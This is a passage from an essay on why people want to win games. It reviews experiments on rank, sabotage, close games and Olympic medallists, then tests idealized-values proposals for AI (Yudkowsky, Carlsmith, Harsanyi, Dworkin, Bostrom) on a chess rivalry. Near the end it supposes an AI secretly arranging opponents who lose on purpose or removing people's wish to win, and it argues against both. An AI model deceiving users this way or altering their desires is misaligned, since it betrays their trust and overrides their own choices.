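Against an engine, winners would enjoy the game less and losers would mind losing less, so the two changes would cancel out in an average. An experiment that reported only averages would therefore show the effect of missing company but not the wish to rank among people. If the play were less gripping when the result mattered less, the third average would fall too, but winners and losers would still be closer together than in the other rows.

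Chess websites could look for the same pattern without misleading anybody. On these numbers, a player who wants human rank and expects to win with probability *p* gets 2 + 6*p* from a game against a person and 4 + 2*p* from one against an engine, so she should choose the person only if she thinks she will probably win. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, she gets 5.6 from playing the person and 5.2 from playing the engine. With a 40 per cent chance, she gets 4.4 and 4.8. Someone who only wanted the struggle would have no such reason to switch. If players tended to leave human opponents for equally strong bots after a run of defeats, and to come back when their confidence returned, that would be fairly good evidence that they cared about beating people.

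## What experiments show about wanting to win

A player who switches from human opponents to bots after a run of defeats reveals a motive she might not mention if asked. Economists and psychologists look for this kind of evidence in the laboratory. They remove the usual rewards of winning, or hold them constant, then observe what people pay for, what they choose to play again and how they look after losing.

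### Paying for a rank that earns nothing

Some of the best evidence that people want to rank above others, even when a higher rank earns them nothing, comes from *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013). The researchers paid 585 students in Rennes and Lyon to turn numbers into letters using an on-screen key, a task they chose because it was dull. Each of the ten rounds lasted up to two minutes and paid one euro whatever the student did, and every cubicle had two magazines for anyone who preferred to read.

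The students were in groups of three, which changed every round. Those who saw only their own score solved an average of 23.15 items per round. Those who also saw how their two partners had done averaged 28.84, about 25 per cent more. Students who saw only their own score did nothing in 7.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 0.6 per cent for those who saw the ranking.

This extra effort has several possible explanations. A student who wanted to do the job well might work harder because the other scores showed her what was possible. But in further versions of the experiment, students could change the ranking after the work was over. Some could buy extra points for themselves, and others could pay to take points away from their partners. A point cost five euro cents and could not earn the buyer anything. About 35 per cent of each group paid at least once. When the computer also showed a gold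 medal for first place and a donkey's hat for last, the shares rose to 41 per cent for buying points and 51 per cent for sabotage.

Someone who valued the ranking only as a measure of excellence would have no reason to buy points, since bought points make it a worse measure. The partners could also see when a student had bought points, so he was paying for a place they knew he had not earned. This counts against the idea that people want only deserved victories. Perhaps a decoding task matters too little for anyone to care about deserving to win it.

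The experiment doesn't separate the wish to rank higher from the wish for esteem. Each student's later groups could see his record of first and last places, which might impress partners who had not seen him buy points. Charness and colleagues made the records public because status depends on other people knowing about it. Keeping the rankings private would show how many people would pay to be first when nobody else knew.

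People who spend money for no material return may also have misunderstood the instructions, or be bored and curious about what a button does. In experiments of this kind, a mistake and a love of winning can lead to the same spending. Charness and colleagues answer that confused students would have chosen their targets at random, whereas students in second place tended to sabotage the leader and those in last place tended to sabotage the person just above them. Students also spent more to break ties. Those who had worked harder sabotaged more, up to a point, which is evidence against boredom, since one would expect bored students to have worked least. These patterns make it unlikely that confusion explains most of the spending.

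Spite is harder to rule out. Charness and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Abbink and Sadrieh in which up to 40 per cent of people destroyed a partner's money for no conventional reason. Every student who could sabotage a partner in the French experiment also saw a ranking, so we can't tell how many would have done it without one. Some students also took misdirected revenge. Those who had lost points in one round tended to sabotage more in the next, though they had new partners and had never learned who was responsible.

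For most students the wish seems to have been weak. In the groups without medals, nearly two thirds of the students never sabotaged anybody. About 7 per cent did so in any given round, so a typical saboteur did it only about twice in ten rounds, at an average cost to himself or herself of 20 cents each time. The results suggest that many people care a little about rank for its own sake, but they are much weaker evidence about an athlete who has wanted a title for ten years.

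The sabotage results give some support to Kohn, who blames the structure of competition rather than the characters of competitors. Ordinary students harmed strangers for no material gain when the rules let them. They also worked less when sabotage was possible, averaging 25.5 items before anyone took points away. But ranking without sabotage raised output and kept it from declining over the ten rounds, which is hard to reconcile with Kohn's comparison of competition to lead paint. Output doesn't measure happiness, though, and a student who kept coming last may have been miserable.

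Kohn also claims that each victory leaves people needing another. In the French experiment, the students who tended to increase their effort in the next round were those who had just come second or last. This suggests that defeat may do more than victory to keep people competing, though it doesn't refute Kohn, who is concerned with people's self-esteem over years.

When all three students in a group came from the same school, they sabotaged each other less but bought more points for themselves. This fits Nozick's idea that people compare themselves mainly with others like them. It also suggests that a person can care more about outranking her peers while being less willing to hurt them.

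### Close games and easy ones

People might want something different from a game than from work such as decoding numbers. Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal (2015), in *Enjoying the possibility of defeat*, tested whether players prefer a close contest to a comfortable lead. Jarrett (2015), in *Why the risk of losing is more fun than an easy win*, describes how 72 undergraduates played a sword game on a Wii and believed that the console controlled their opponent. A researcher hidden nearby was actually playing against them, and he had practised enough to keep the scores as close as he liked. The students felt most competent when they were well ahead, but they enjoyed the game most when they were only slightly ahead.

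In a second experiment, other students played two games twice each, winning one easily both times and the other narrowly. When they chose one for a final round, 69 per cent picked the game they had won narrowly. Those who preferred the easy one had tended to worry more about performing well. In Medical Xpress' *Enjoying the possibility of defeat* (2014), Abuhamdeh said that uncertainty about success can conflict with the appeal of feeling competent.

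This supports Nguyen's claim that players want a struggle. It counts against the idea that they mainly want to feel skilled, since the easy wins would have done more to make them feel that way. Hurka could say that a narrow win is a greater achievement because it is harder, even if it leaves the winner less pleased with her ability.

But the students had won both of the games they were choosing between. A person who cares only about winning could choose the more exciting of two wins, so Kretchmar, who thinks victory is worth having for itself, could accept the result without changing his view. To test his view against Nguyen's, researchers would have to offer players a choice between a narrow defeat and an easy win.

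A later experiment came close to this comparison. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, recruited 311 adults online to play *Explorers vs Owls* against a program. In this short board game, players move figures to collect coins. The program adjusted its moves to bring the final score close to a target, which was an easy win for some players, a draw for others and a heavy defeat for the rest. After two full games, the players rated their enjoyment and could play again without further pay.

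| Program's target | Players who won their last game | Average enjoyment | Chose to play again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player wins by 15 | 100% | 39.3 | 20% |
| Draw | 12.8% | 38.2 | 29% |
| Player loses by 15 | 5.9% | 37.5 | 30% |

The differences in enjoyment and in choosing to play again were small enough to be due to chance. The program aimed for a draw in the middle group, but 63 per cent of these players lost their last game, mostly by a few points. They still enjoyed it almost as much as the players who had all won easily. The gap in enjoyment was 1.1 points, about a seventh of the standard deviation (the typical spread between players).

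The players in the third group had little suspense and hardly any wins, but they enjoyed the game nearly as much as the other two groups did. On the values used earlier for close matches and mismatches, they should have been much less happy. The pleasure of a close game may have made up for the disappointment of losing, which might explain why the first two groups were so similar, but it doesn't explain the third group's enjoyment. Most likely, few of these players cared much about winning. They were new to the game, were paid to play, and spent only about seven minutes on it on average. Cutting and colleagues also suggest that the game's novelty may have hidden any effect of the score.

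The paper reports a weak link between winning and choosing to play again, and takes it to mean that easier games keep people playing. This is hard to reconcile with its table, where the group in which everyone won was the least likely to continue. Only about 20 people won in the other two groups, and more than half of them would have had to play again for winners overall to be more likely to continue than everyone else.

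Cutting and colleagues criticize an earlier experiment, apparently that of Abuhamdeh and his co-authors, because the experimenter controlled the score by hand and may have been imprecise or biased. Their own study was larger, and they registered their predictions in advance. It is good evidence that closeness doesn't make every game more enjoyable, but weaker evidence about games that people already love. A meta-analysis they cite found a small positive relation between intrinsic motivation and a balance of difficulty and skill, though most of its studies relied on players' own judgements of both.

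They also describe research on an online maths game, in which people generally played longer the easier it was. But when players deliberately chose the difficulty, they played longest at a middling level. This fits Suits's definition of a game rather well, because his players accept their obstacles voluntarily. An experimenter who assigns people a difficult opponent may remove part of what makes difficulty attractive.

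Improvement may also affect how much people enjoy a game. The program in the board game adjusted to each player, so people's scores hardly changed between games even if they were learning. *Leveling up fun*, a study of video games, found that learning progress, expectations and success all influence enjoyment. A player who is improving may enjoy a string of defeats that would bore someone who isn't.

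### Competition and later interest

Critics of competition worry about its lasting effects as well as whether people enjoy it at the time. Psychologists have mostly studied these effects through cognitive evaluation theory, which Standage, Duda and Pensgaard (2005), in *The effect of Competitive Outcome*, trace to the psychologist Edward Deci. The theory holds that people have more intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake, when they feel competent and free. Winning can therefore increase this motivation by showing a player that she is good at the task, while pressure to win can reduce it by making playing feel like an obligation.

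In experiments of this kind, losers generally end up less interested in the task than winners. Telling losers that they have met a fixed standard helps keep them interested. This suggests that losers lose interest partly because they feel incompetent, which they need not feel if they can judge their play by something other than the result. A runner who finishes last, for example, could judge her race by whether she met a five-minute target for 1,500 metres.

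Kohn's stronger claim is that people can get everything worthwhile in competition by cooperating. John Tauer and Judith Harackiewicz tested something close to this in 2004 with children shooting basketballs at a summer camp. According to Save My Exams, a revision website, one group of participants was 36 boys with an average age of 12, whom the researchers matched by ability. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes three arrangements. Some children each took ten free throws and tried to beat the others, some worked in pairs to raise their joint average by one shot, and some helped a partner while trying to beat another pair.

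In three basketball experiments, children enjoyed plain competition and plain cooperation about equally. They were consistently most motivated when pairs competed against pairs, and in two of the experiments they also shot best that way. Adding an opponent thus improved on cooperation alone, which is a fairly good answer to Kohn. Half the pairs still had to lose, but the arrangement seems to have been worth it on average.

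The result also supports part of Kohn's case, because competition without a partner was no better than cooperation. An opponent and a target of one extra shot may also differ in how exciting they are, apart from whether somebody has to lose, so a cooperative game with a more dramatic goal might have done better. Defenders of competition can't assume that the children's enjoyment came from wanting to beat others.

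*Increasing motivation in robot-aided arm rehabilitation with competitive and cooperative gameplay* reports another experiment, in which 30 adults without impairments played alone, against a partner and with a partner. Their median enjoyment scores were 21 alone, 24 in competition and 23 in cooperation, and only the differences between playing alone and playing with somebody were statistically significant. They felt most pressure when competing and most competent when cooperating. Fifteen preferred competition and thirteen preferred cooperation.

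Preferences are so evenly divided that an average is a poor guide to any particular player. Some people apparently find pressure exciting, and others would rather avoid it. Kohn may be right about the second group, and a school that makes every child compete probably serves them badly. But the first group wouldn't necessarily be better off with Orlick's cooperative musical chairs.

### Second and third place

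The best-known research on how defeat feels concerns Olympic medallists. In *When less is more*, Medvec, Madey and Gilovich (1995) had people watch television footage of the 1992 Summer Games and rate the expressions of silver and bronze medallists from 1 (agony) to 10 (ecstasy). According to LAist, silver medallists averaged 4.8 just after their events and bronze medallists averaged 7.1. At the medal ceremonies, the averages were 4.3 for silver and 5.7 for bronze.

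Bronze medallists looked happier than silver medallists, which Medvec and colleagues attributed to what each athlete could most easily imagine happening instead. A silver medallist thinks about having nearly won gold, while a bronze medallist thinks about having nearly missed a medal. If athletes cared only about rank, silver medallists should have looked happier. The finding is equally hard to reconcile with the view that victory only measures excellence, since silver medallists have normally performed better.

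Some of the difference may come from how tournaments work. In basketball, the silver-medal team has just lost the final, while the bronze-medal team has just won its last match. *Expectations and emotions of Olympic athletes* (McGraw, Mellers and Tetlock, 2005) reports that the gap in the 1992 data shrinks without such cases, though it doesn't disappear. These cases set the wish to win a match against the wish to rank higher, because the silver medallists rank higher but have just lost. The smaller gap without them suggests that a higher rank doesn't fully make up for the hurt of losing a match.

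McGraw and colleagues then studied the 2000 Games, leaving out athletes who had just won or lost a match for their medal. Twenty-six students with no interest in sport watched silent clips and rated how happy the athletes looked, without knowing where they had finished. Gold medallists averaged 7.9, silver medallists 6.6, bronze medallists 6.3 and athletes without medals 4.3. This time the ratings followed the finishing order, although the clips included only 20 of silver medallists and 12 of bronze medallists. But bronze medallists who had not expected a medal looked happier than silver medallists who had expected gold.

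To explain this, McGraw and colleagues use a formula from what they call decision affect theory. Apart from a function that converts feelings into ratings, it says

pleasure = *u*(result) + *d* × (1 − *s*),

where *u* is the value of the result to the athlete, *d* is her elation or disappointment at how it compares with what she expected, and *s* is how likely she had thought the result was. The more surprising the result, the more the comparison counts.

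Suppose, using invented values, that a gold medal is worth 10, silver 7, bronze 6 and no medal 3. Suppose also that *d* is the result minus the expected result, and that each athlete had given her actual result a 20 per cent chance. A silver medallist who expected gold feels 7 − 3 × 0.8 = 4.6, while a bronze medallist who expected no medal feels 6 + 3 × 0.8 = 8.4. The silver medallist is less happy even though her medal is worth more.

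The simple difference probably makes disappointment look too mild. McGraw and colleagues asked 77 students how athletes would feel after various results, and they predicted that falling short of an expectation would hurt much more than beating one would please. If they were right, a match between two people who both expect to win could easily cause the loser more pain than it gives the winner extra pleasure. Kohn could use this as an argument against competition, but it also supports having realistic expectations.

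Hedgcock, Luangrath and Webster (2021), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Facial Expressions Among Olympic Medalists*, repeated the comparison with software that measures facial expressions. They analysed medal-stand photographs of 413 athletes from 67 countries at the Games of 2000 to 2016. Bronze medallists again looked happier than silver medallists on average. Luangrath and Hedgcock (2024), in *For many Olympic medalists, silver stings more than bronze*, add that gold medallists were far more likely to smile than silver or bronze medallists, and that athletes who had beaten *Sports Illustrated*'s predictions smiled more whatever their medal. The team found evidence both that silver medallists compare themselves with the winner and that they had expected more.

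Whether bronze medallists are happier than silver medallists remains somewhat unsettled. FORRT's *When less is more*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the 2021 study and marks it as successful. This makes the original finding look firmer than it is, since McGraw and colleagues found the opposite. A later study by Mark Allen, Sarah Knipler and Amy Chan also challenged the finding, according to The Psychologist. In that study, 20 people rated photographs of 486 medallists from the 2016 Games, cropped to hide the medals. The results did support the idea that second and third place lead athletes to imagine different alternatives.

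Even a settled result would only be about athletes' facial expressions, which may not match their feelings. Luangrath and Hedgcock warn that people fake smiles for cameras and sometimes smile because they feel awkward. An athlete on the podium may also look solemn because she thinks the occasion calls for it.

The medal studies give Kretchmar some support, because athletes still seem to care about the result at the ceremony, just after an intense struggle. But a striving player can keep her wish to win for a whole season, so a ceremony on the same day is too soon to show whether she has given it up. Photographs of the same athletes watching recordings of their finals ten years later would be more useful.

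### From present motives to considered ones

These experiments measure what people want, enjoy or do now, not what they would want after informed reflection. A student who pays 20 cents to push a stranger into third place wants to rank higher. He might be ashamed of that the next morning, or he might laugh and say it livened up a boring hour. Likewise, we can't tell from a silver medallist's grimace whether she would choose to care less.

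A small change to the French experiment would make it a closer test of whether the wish to win survives informed reflection. At the end of a session, the experimenters could show each student what he had bought, whom he had sabotaged and how those people had felt about it. They could then invite everyone back the next day and let each student decide in advance whether to give up his own option to sabotage. He should not be able to remove other people's option, since he might do that just to protect himself. If many saboteurs gave up their own option, that would be evidence that they had a wish they did not want to have.

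A longer study would be better for players who care about their game. Researchers could recruit several hundred members of tennis or chess clubs and first measure the three wishes separately, by offering a choice of opponents, a private ranking and a public ranking, each for a small price. Half the players would then spend several weeks in something like Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, repeatedly considering their own match records, where their wish to win came from, what it had done for their play and their friendships, and what the people they had beaten said about losing. A critic and a defender of competition would choose the material together, so that neither could use it to moralize. The other half would spend the same time studying the history of their game.

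Afterwards, the researchers would repeat the measurements and ask the player Railton's question, whether she wants to have the wish to win in her next match. A month after that match, they would ask whether the result still mattered to her. The main views predict different answers.

| View | Wants to want to win next time | A month after winning |
|---|---|---|
| Victory measures excellence | Only while she has no better evidence of how she played | Glad that she played well |
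| Players want the struggle | Yes | Glad of the match, whoever won |
| Winning itself is worth wanting | Yes | Glad that she won |
| Reflection removes the wish to beat others | No | Indifferent to having beaten someone |

If 35 per cent of the comparison group paid for a higher rank at the end of the study, and reflection reduced this to 25 per cent, the researchers would need about 330 players in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to wait a few months before the final measurements, because players who have just spent weeks discussing their motives may say what they think the researchers want to hear.

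The reflecting players might also lose interest simply because thinking about anything for weeks makes it dull. To check, the researchers could have a third group do the same exercise with a wish that hardly anyone considers a mistake, such as wanting to improve their backhand. If that wish faded just as much, it would suggest that the exercise weakens desires whether or not they rest on a mistake.

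## What a target built from idealized values should protect

A study like that would show how a few weeks of reflection affect the wish to win among several hundred club players. An AI system with an idealized-values target would have to predict the effect on everyone of far more reflection than anyone has ever done, and then act on that prediction. How it treated games would depend on how its designers defined the target and on exactly what players wish for when they wish to win.

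### Wishes that cancel and wishes that add up

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown together into more of the people we wish we were. He distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his volition is to have box B, and giving him box A would not help him.

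In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. A system that can read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. A chess player who wants to crush a rival because of an old grudge may be in Fred's position, unless she would still want to win after the grudge had faded. The system imagines a calmer Fred only to learn what he would want, and it leaves the real Fred's hatred unchanged.

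Three things limit how far the system can trust such a prediction. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person might come to want either of two things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with a player who sulks when he loses and is bored when he wins. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. The system acts only on predicted wishes that cohere, meaning that many people would strongly agree and few would strongly object. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If people would want nothing coherent, the system must accept that result.

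Two rivals' wishes to win are about as incoherent as wishes can be. Suppose Ruth and Omar play chess every Thursday and are equally good. Ruth's wish to win tonight directly opposes Omar's, but both want a good game under fair conditions, and these wishes support each other. Yudkowsky draws a similar contrast between enemies, whose hatreds cancel out, and Gandhi and Martin Luther King, whose love for everyone adds up. With the values used earlier for a close match, the total is 10 whoever wins. A system that added up these values would have a strong reason to let the match happen and none to favor either player. Coherence in Yudkowsky's sense depends more on agreement than on addition, but it leads to the same conclusion here.

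Yudkowsky also wanted the system to be cautious about acting on people's idealized wishes and quick to heed their objections. If our distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, if those selves found competition pointless, the system would have little reason to abolish chess clubs. It would have more reason to act if they were horrified by a particular contest, such as a fight to the death. He hoped people would choose a few background rules they could understand and use, rather than have a machine optimize every detail of their lives.

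He did not consider the details final. According to a note in the essay, it was out of date after two days, and by the end he had made the rules about coherence optional. He also thought that guessing what such a system would do was fun, useless and distracting, and he charged members of his mailing list $10 to do it for 48 hours. What follows is partly that kind of guesswork, because a proposal is hard to assess without trying it on an example.

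### Challenge, and being best at something

A few years later Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on what would make a very good future worth living in. *Fun Theory*, a short summary, lists challenge, pleasure, love, learning and social interaction among the many things a good life needs. *High Challenge* (2008) starts from the prophecy that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. Since games take effort too, Yudkowsky imagines programs playing the hard parts, until people sit forever in front of a screen showing that they have won. He thinks something has gone wrong by then. He would rather remove low-quality work to make room for high-quality work, and he thinks we can value a whole course of events as well as its end state.

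Players of online games have met the same problem. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* quotes the rule that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and complains that *World of Warcraft* lost something valuable when it removed the work.

*High Challenge* also raises the question of what a contest should measure when people can redesign themselves. Yudkowsky remarks that runners race with leg muscles they didn't design, so a race between robot cars is a purer contest between their designers. Several readers objected that the designers didn't design their own brains either. He answered that he had said "purer", not "pure". The readers seem to have the stronger case, because most people who watch a footrace want to see who runs fastest and don't care who designed the muscles. But if anyone could buy any muscles, runners would have to agree on limits, much as boxers have weight classes, or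 there would be little left to find out.

The most relevant essay on rivalry itself is Yudkowsky's *Dunbar's Function*, named after Robin Dunbar, who estimated from primate brains that people can manage communities of about 150. Yudkowsky calls a literal reading of that number more or less bogus but keeps the idea that people now compare themselves with far too many others. It would be easier to find something important to be the best at in a band of hunter-gatherers. He calls people's habit of judging their lives by comparison perhaps one of the least pleasant things about human nature, but he would be slow to alter the emotion and would look first at changing people's surroundings.

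Dividing eight billion people into communities of 150 would create about 53 million communities, each with its own best chess player. The other 149 people in each would need something else to be best at, and the essay admits that some specialties would be artificial, such as playing tennis with a football. Local champions would also have to avoid thinking about players in other communities. Nozick's villager was proud of his basketball shooting only until Jerry West arrived, and anyone with an online chess rating can already compare themselves with players around the world. Smaller communities would therefore help people who want to beat those they know much more than people who want to be the best in the world.

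### One wish and several ways of idealizing it

Yudkowsky's proposal assumes there is a fact about what Ruth would want if she knew more and were more the person she wished to be. Carlsmith, whose essay supplied the example of Alfred and the robot puppy, doubts that there is a single such fact. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers would be glad to have read it, but it isn't clear whether they would be wiser or brainwashed. He also thinks the order in which people learn things may affect what they end up wanting.

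Ruth's wish to win could easily go either way. The predictions in the table are guesses, but each seems plausible.

| What the procedure does to Ruth | What might happen to her wish to win |
|---|---|
| Gives her complete knowledge, including perfect play | It fades, because no position is uncertain any longer |
| Begins with vivid acquaintance with how her opponents felt after losing | It weakens |
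| Begins with her best matches, both won and lost | It grows stronger |
| Makes her more like her own ideal, a fierce but generous competitor | It stays, but she stops gloating |

The two middle procedures could eventually give her the same facts, but in a different order. If she first heard that a beaten opponent had cried in his car, she might come to see her best matches as a slightly shameful pleasure. If she began with the matches, she might see his tears as part of why the matches mattered to both players.

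Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing an idealization procedure. Designers could look for one that is best regardless of what anyone thinks, and full information is the natural candidate. But information doesn't settle how Ruth should weigh a good match against an opponent's bad evening. Designers could instead use whichever procedure Ruth now favours, but she may be undecided, and this method gives special authority to her wishes about her wishes. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. Most of us would side with the second desire, but he asks why it should take priority merely because it is about the first. Finally, designers could let the idealized Ruth choose how to idealize Ruth, which is circular. Whether she emerged with no competitive feeling or as fierce as ever, she would probably approve of the process that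 had made her so.

He allows that the procedures might converge, or at least agree in ruling some things out. For example, hardly any would support Ruth poisoning her opponents. Beyond that, he thinks a person has to decide which of her possible selves to listen to, and that this is closer to shaping herself than to discovering something.

That may be good advice for Ruth, but a system acting for billions of people can't choose for them this way without imposing one of the answers. Yudkowsky calls it spread when plausible procedures disagree, as they do here about the wish to win, and he would have the system leave options open. Another reason to leave the wish alone is that people who still want to win can decide to stop, whereas people who had lost the wish might see no reason to get it back. A critic of competition could object that leaving things alone isn't neutral, because losers go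 on losing in the meantime. That objection is strong where losers can't leave, but weaker for Omar, who can stop coming on Thursdays.

### Two older filters

Economists and philosophers faced a version of this problem long before anyone proposed having a machine solve it. If public policy should satisfy people's preferences, it seems to follow that a sadist's preferences count too. John Harsanyi and Ronald Dworkin each proposed a way to exclude some preferences. Although neither was writing about chess, the wish to beat a willing opponent is a good test of both proposals.

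Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, filters preferences in two steps in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. He then excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are true in this sense, because he thinks utilitarianism rests on goodwill between members of a moral community. He still counts a spiteful person as a member of that community and ignores only the spiteful preferences.

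Ruth's wish passes if she bears Omar no ill will. One way to check is to ask how she would feel if he lost and didn't mind. A malicious player would be disappointed, while one who just wanted to win would be relieved or might not notice. To test for envy, suppose Omar wins a tournament Ruth never entered. If she would rather the organizers had cancelled it, she is envious by Nozick's definition, because she would rather nobody had a thing than that someone else had it when she didn't. Harsanyi would ignore that preference but still count her wish to win on Thursday.

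Harsanyi's filter can change how much a match is worth. In the earlier example, the loser minded losing by 10 and ended up with −5, and the match was worth 3 in total. Suppose 3 of those 10 points are disappointment and 7 are resentment of the winner. The filter removes the 7, which leaves the loser with 2 and raises the total to 10. This seems too convenient, because the loser feels just as bad as before, and a utilitarian would normally care about that whatever the cause. It seems better to use the filter only to decide which wishes a system should try to fulfil, and to have the system still count all of the loser's misery.

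In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about who else should get them. He thinks that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals, because some people's interests then count twice. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes, swimmers benefit from those people's preferences as well as their own.

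The wish to win seems personal, since Ruth wants a victory for herself. Omar's defeat follows from her victory, but people needn't want everything that follows from what they want. A job applicant doesn't usually hope that the other candidates stay unemployed. Kretchmar's athlete is a harder case because she partly values having beaten someone, which makes another person's defeat part of what she wants. Still, she only needs to beat somebody who was trying. If she wants Omar in particular to be humbled, her preference is at least partly external.

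The wish to rank higher is harder to classify. Ruth climbs the club ladder when Omar loses to her or to anyone else, so her preference about her own place also gives her preferences about games she isn't in. Dworkin recognized that preferences about one's own life can be mixed with preferences about other people. He describes a white law student who wants white classmates for the sake of his own studies, but only because of his prejudices about other people. Ruth's interest in Omar's other results is far more innocent, but a system that acted on it would still be interfering in other people's matches.

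His distinction is most useful when applied to spectators. India has about 1.4 billion people and New Zealand about 5 million, so a system that counted every supporter's wish would have an overwhelming reason to let India win whenever the two played each other at cricket. Discounting fans' external preferences removes that reason, and so does the fact that most fans, like most players, would be disgusted to learn that a machine had arranged the result.

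Yudkowsky would object to building either filter into an AI system at the start. The decision to extrapolate compassion and ignore hatred would itself come from a human mind, and he would rather have the system extrapolate the judgement behind it. He expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He admits that if most people's volitions turned out to be nasty, the system might do nasty things to the rest, and he relies on safeguards such as a "Last Judge", a person who inspects the predicted outcome and can only approve it or call it off. Harsanyi's and Dworkin's filters offer more protection against a spiteful majority, but less against mistakes in the filters themselves. All three approaches allow a wish to beat a willing opponent in a fair match, provided the wish would survive the player's own reflection.

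### Four policies for Ruth and Omar

Suppose Ruth and Omar each want a deserved victory, which means winning by playing better than an opponent who is trying. A powerful AI system designed to help them could guarantee each of them victories, supply opponents who secretly lose on purpose, protect fair contests between willing rivals, or remove their wish for a deserved victory.

Ruth and Omar can't both be guaranteed a win on the same night, so suppose the system announces that Ruth will win in odd weeks and Omar in even ones. Over 100 weeks each would win 50 games, the same as the average for two equal players who simply play. But the wins would be worthless, because Ruth would win in week seven however she played. The system could do slightly better by always pairing her with beginners, though other people would have to fill that role. Ruth would then win through her own moves, and nobody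 could say she didn't deserve it, but she would have given up the struggle and most of the achievement.

The system could avoid the announcement by giving Ruth and Omar opponents, human or machine, who play well for forty moves and then secretly blunder on purpose. Both would enjoy what they think is a long run of brilliant wins, but neither would have what they wished for. The system would have given them box A, and Fred had at least asked for his box. An idealized-values target rules this out almost by definition, since Ruth would stop enjoying these wins as soon as she learned the losses were deliberate.

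The problem is that the opponent loses on purpose. If a computer is openly set to Ruth's level before the game and then plays as well as it can within that limit, her wins depend on her. The program in Cutting and colleagues' board game kept steering towards a target score, so its players' wins did not depend on them in the same way. Ruth might also ask for the deception, as some people ask not to be told how ill they are. A system could have reason to respect that request, but it would be giving her comfort, not deserved victories. Parents do something similar when they let small children win, and they usually stop once the child is old enough to mind.

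The third policy is much less ambitious. The system finds opponents of about the right strength, catches cheats, limits the stakes and ensures that anyone can leave, but it does not interfere with the result. Ruth wins only if she earns it, and she will have bad spells. In any ten games between equals with no draws, a given player has about a 5 per cent chance of losing eight or more. The system would have to allow this, even though it is meant to help her. This is roughly what a good chess club does now, and it fits Yudkowsky's hope for background rules that leave people to run their own lives.

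| Policy | Wins each player is credited with in 100 games | Deserved wins against a real rival | Does it still work if the players know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee victories in turn | 50 | 0 | The results stand, but they mean nothing |
| Secretly losing opponents | 100 | 0 | No |
| Fair contests | About 50 | About 50 | Yes |
| Remove the wish | About 50, if they still play | About 50, but neither wants them | Only if they would agree to it |

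Removing the wish to win would permanently end the bad spells. It would also be the easiest way to leave no wish unsatisfied, and a system that could alter desires could "satisfy" almost any desire this way. The target must therefore refer to what Ruth, as she is now, would want after reflecting in a way she could accept, and ignore what she would say once the wish was gone. If reflection did lead her to want the wish removed, the system could offer to help. But the offer also affects Omar. If Ruth stops caring who wins, she will probably stop defending bad positions for two hours, and he will lose the opponent he wanted. He has no right to keep her competitive for his sake, but his loss still matters, and a system that considered each person separately would overlook it.

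Someone who agrees with Kohn might object that the third policy protects a bad habit just because people have it. That objection would be right if every reasonable way of idealizing people removed the wish to beat others, and a system should then help people towards other games. Until someone shows that, the third policy has the advantage of leaving people free to give up competition. Imposing the fourth policy would take the choice away from people who would have kept the wish.

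### Games in Bostrom's and Danaher's utopias

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which machines do everything better than people and people can redesign their own minds. Work is pointless there, and so is much of what people now do in their free time, since a machine could choose presents or bring up children better. Bostrom thinks life could still be good in several ways, including pleasure, rich experience and activities people do for their own sake. He adds what he calls artificial purpose, and he discusses Suits's games at some length. If a person adopts a goal that she must reach by her own efforts, no machine can reach it for her, so she has a real reason to try.

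A deserved victory is a goal that Ruth has to achieve herself, since a machine that beat Omar on her behalf would have won the match itself. Having a rival also helps with the usual complaint about artificial purposes, which is that someone who can choose a goal can drop it as soon as it becomes a nuisance. Omar has kept Thursday free and has been studying Ruth's openings all week, so she has a reason to turn up and try that doesn't depend on her mood.

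Bostrom also considers whether the desire to have more than other people might keep people striving in an age of plenty. People may want this for its own sake or for the advantages it brings, and the desire could motivate them endlessly because their rivals grow richer as they do. But most people could never satisfy it, so a solved world that relied on it to prevent boredom would still be full of people who had less than their rivals.

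John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) is more favourable to games. Danaher thinks most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. He compares a "cyborg utopia", in which people upgrade themselves to keep up with machines, with a "virtual utopia", in which they stop trying to keep up and devote themselves to lower-stakes pursuits, especially games. He prefers the second, partly because the first could keep people competing for jobs indefinitely. He accepts that the outcomes of games are trivial, but argues that players can still develop skill, achieve difficult things and enjoy each other's company. Hurka would answer that these players still can't feed anyone who would otherwise go hungry.

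Danaher would see little wrong with boxing if medicine could heal any injury, and he doesn't count deception in Diplomacy as lying because the players expect it. The first point is persuasive about physical injuries, and the second holds for friends who like the game. But in Nguyen's example, an angry husband suggests Diplomacy because he knows his wife will hate it. He breaks no rules, yet he makes her miserable in a way that better medicine would not prevent.

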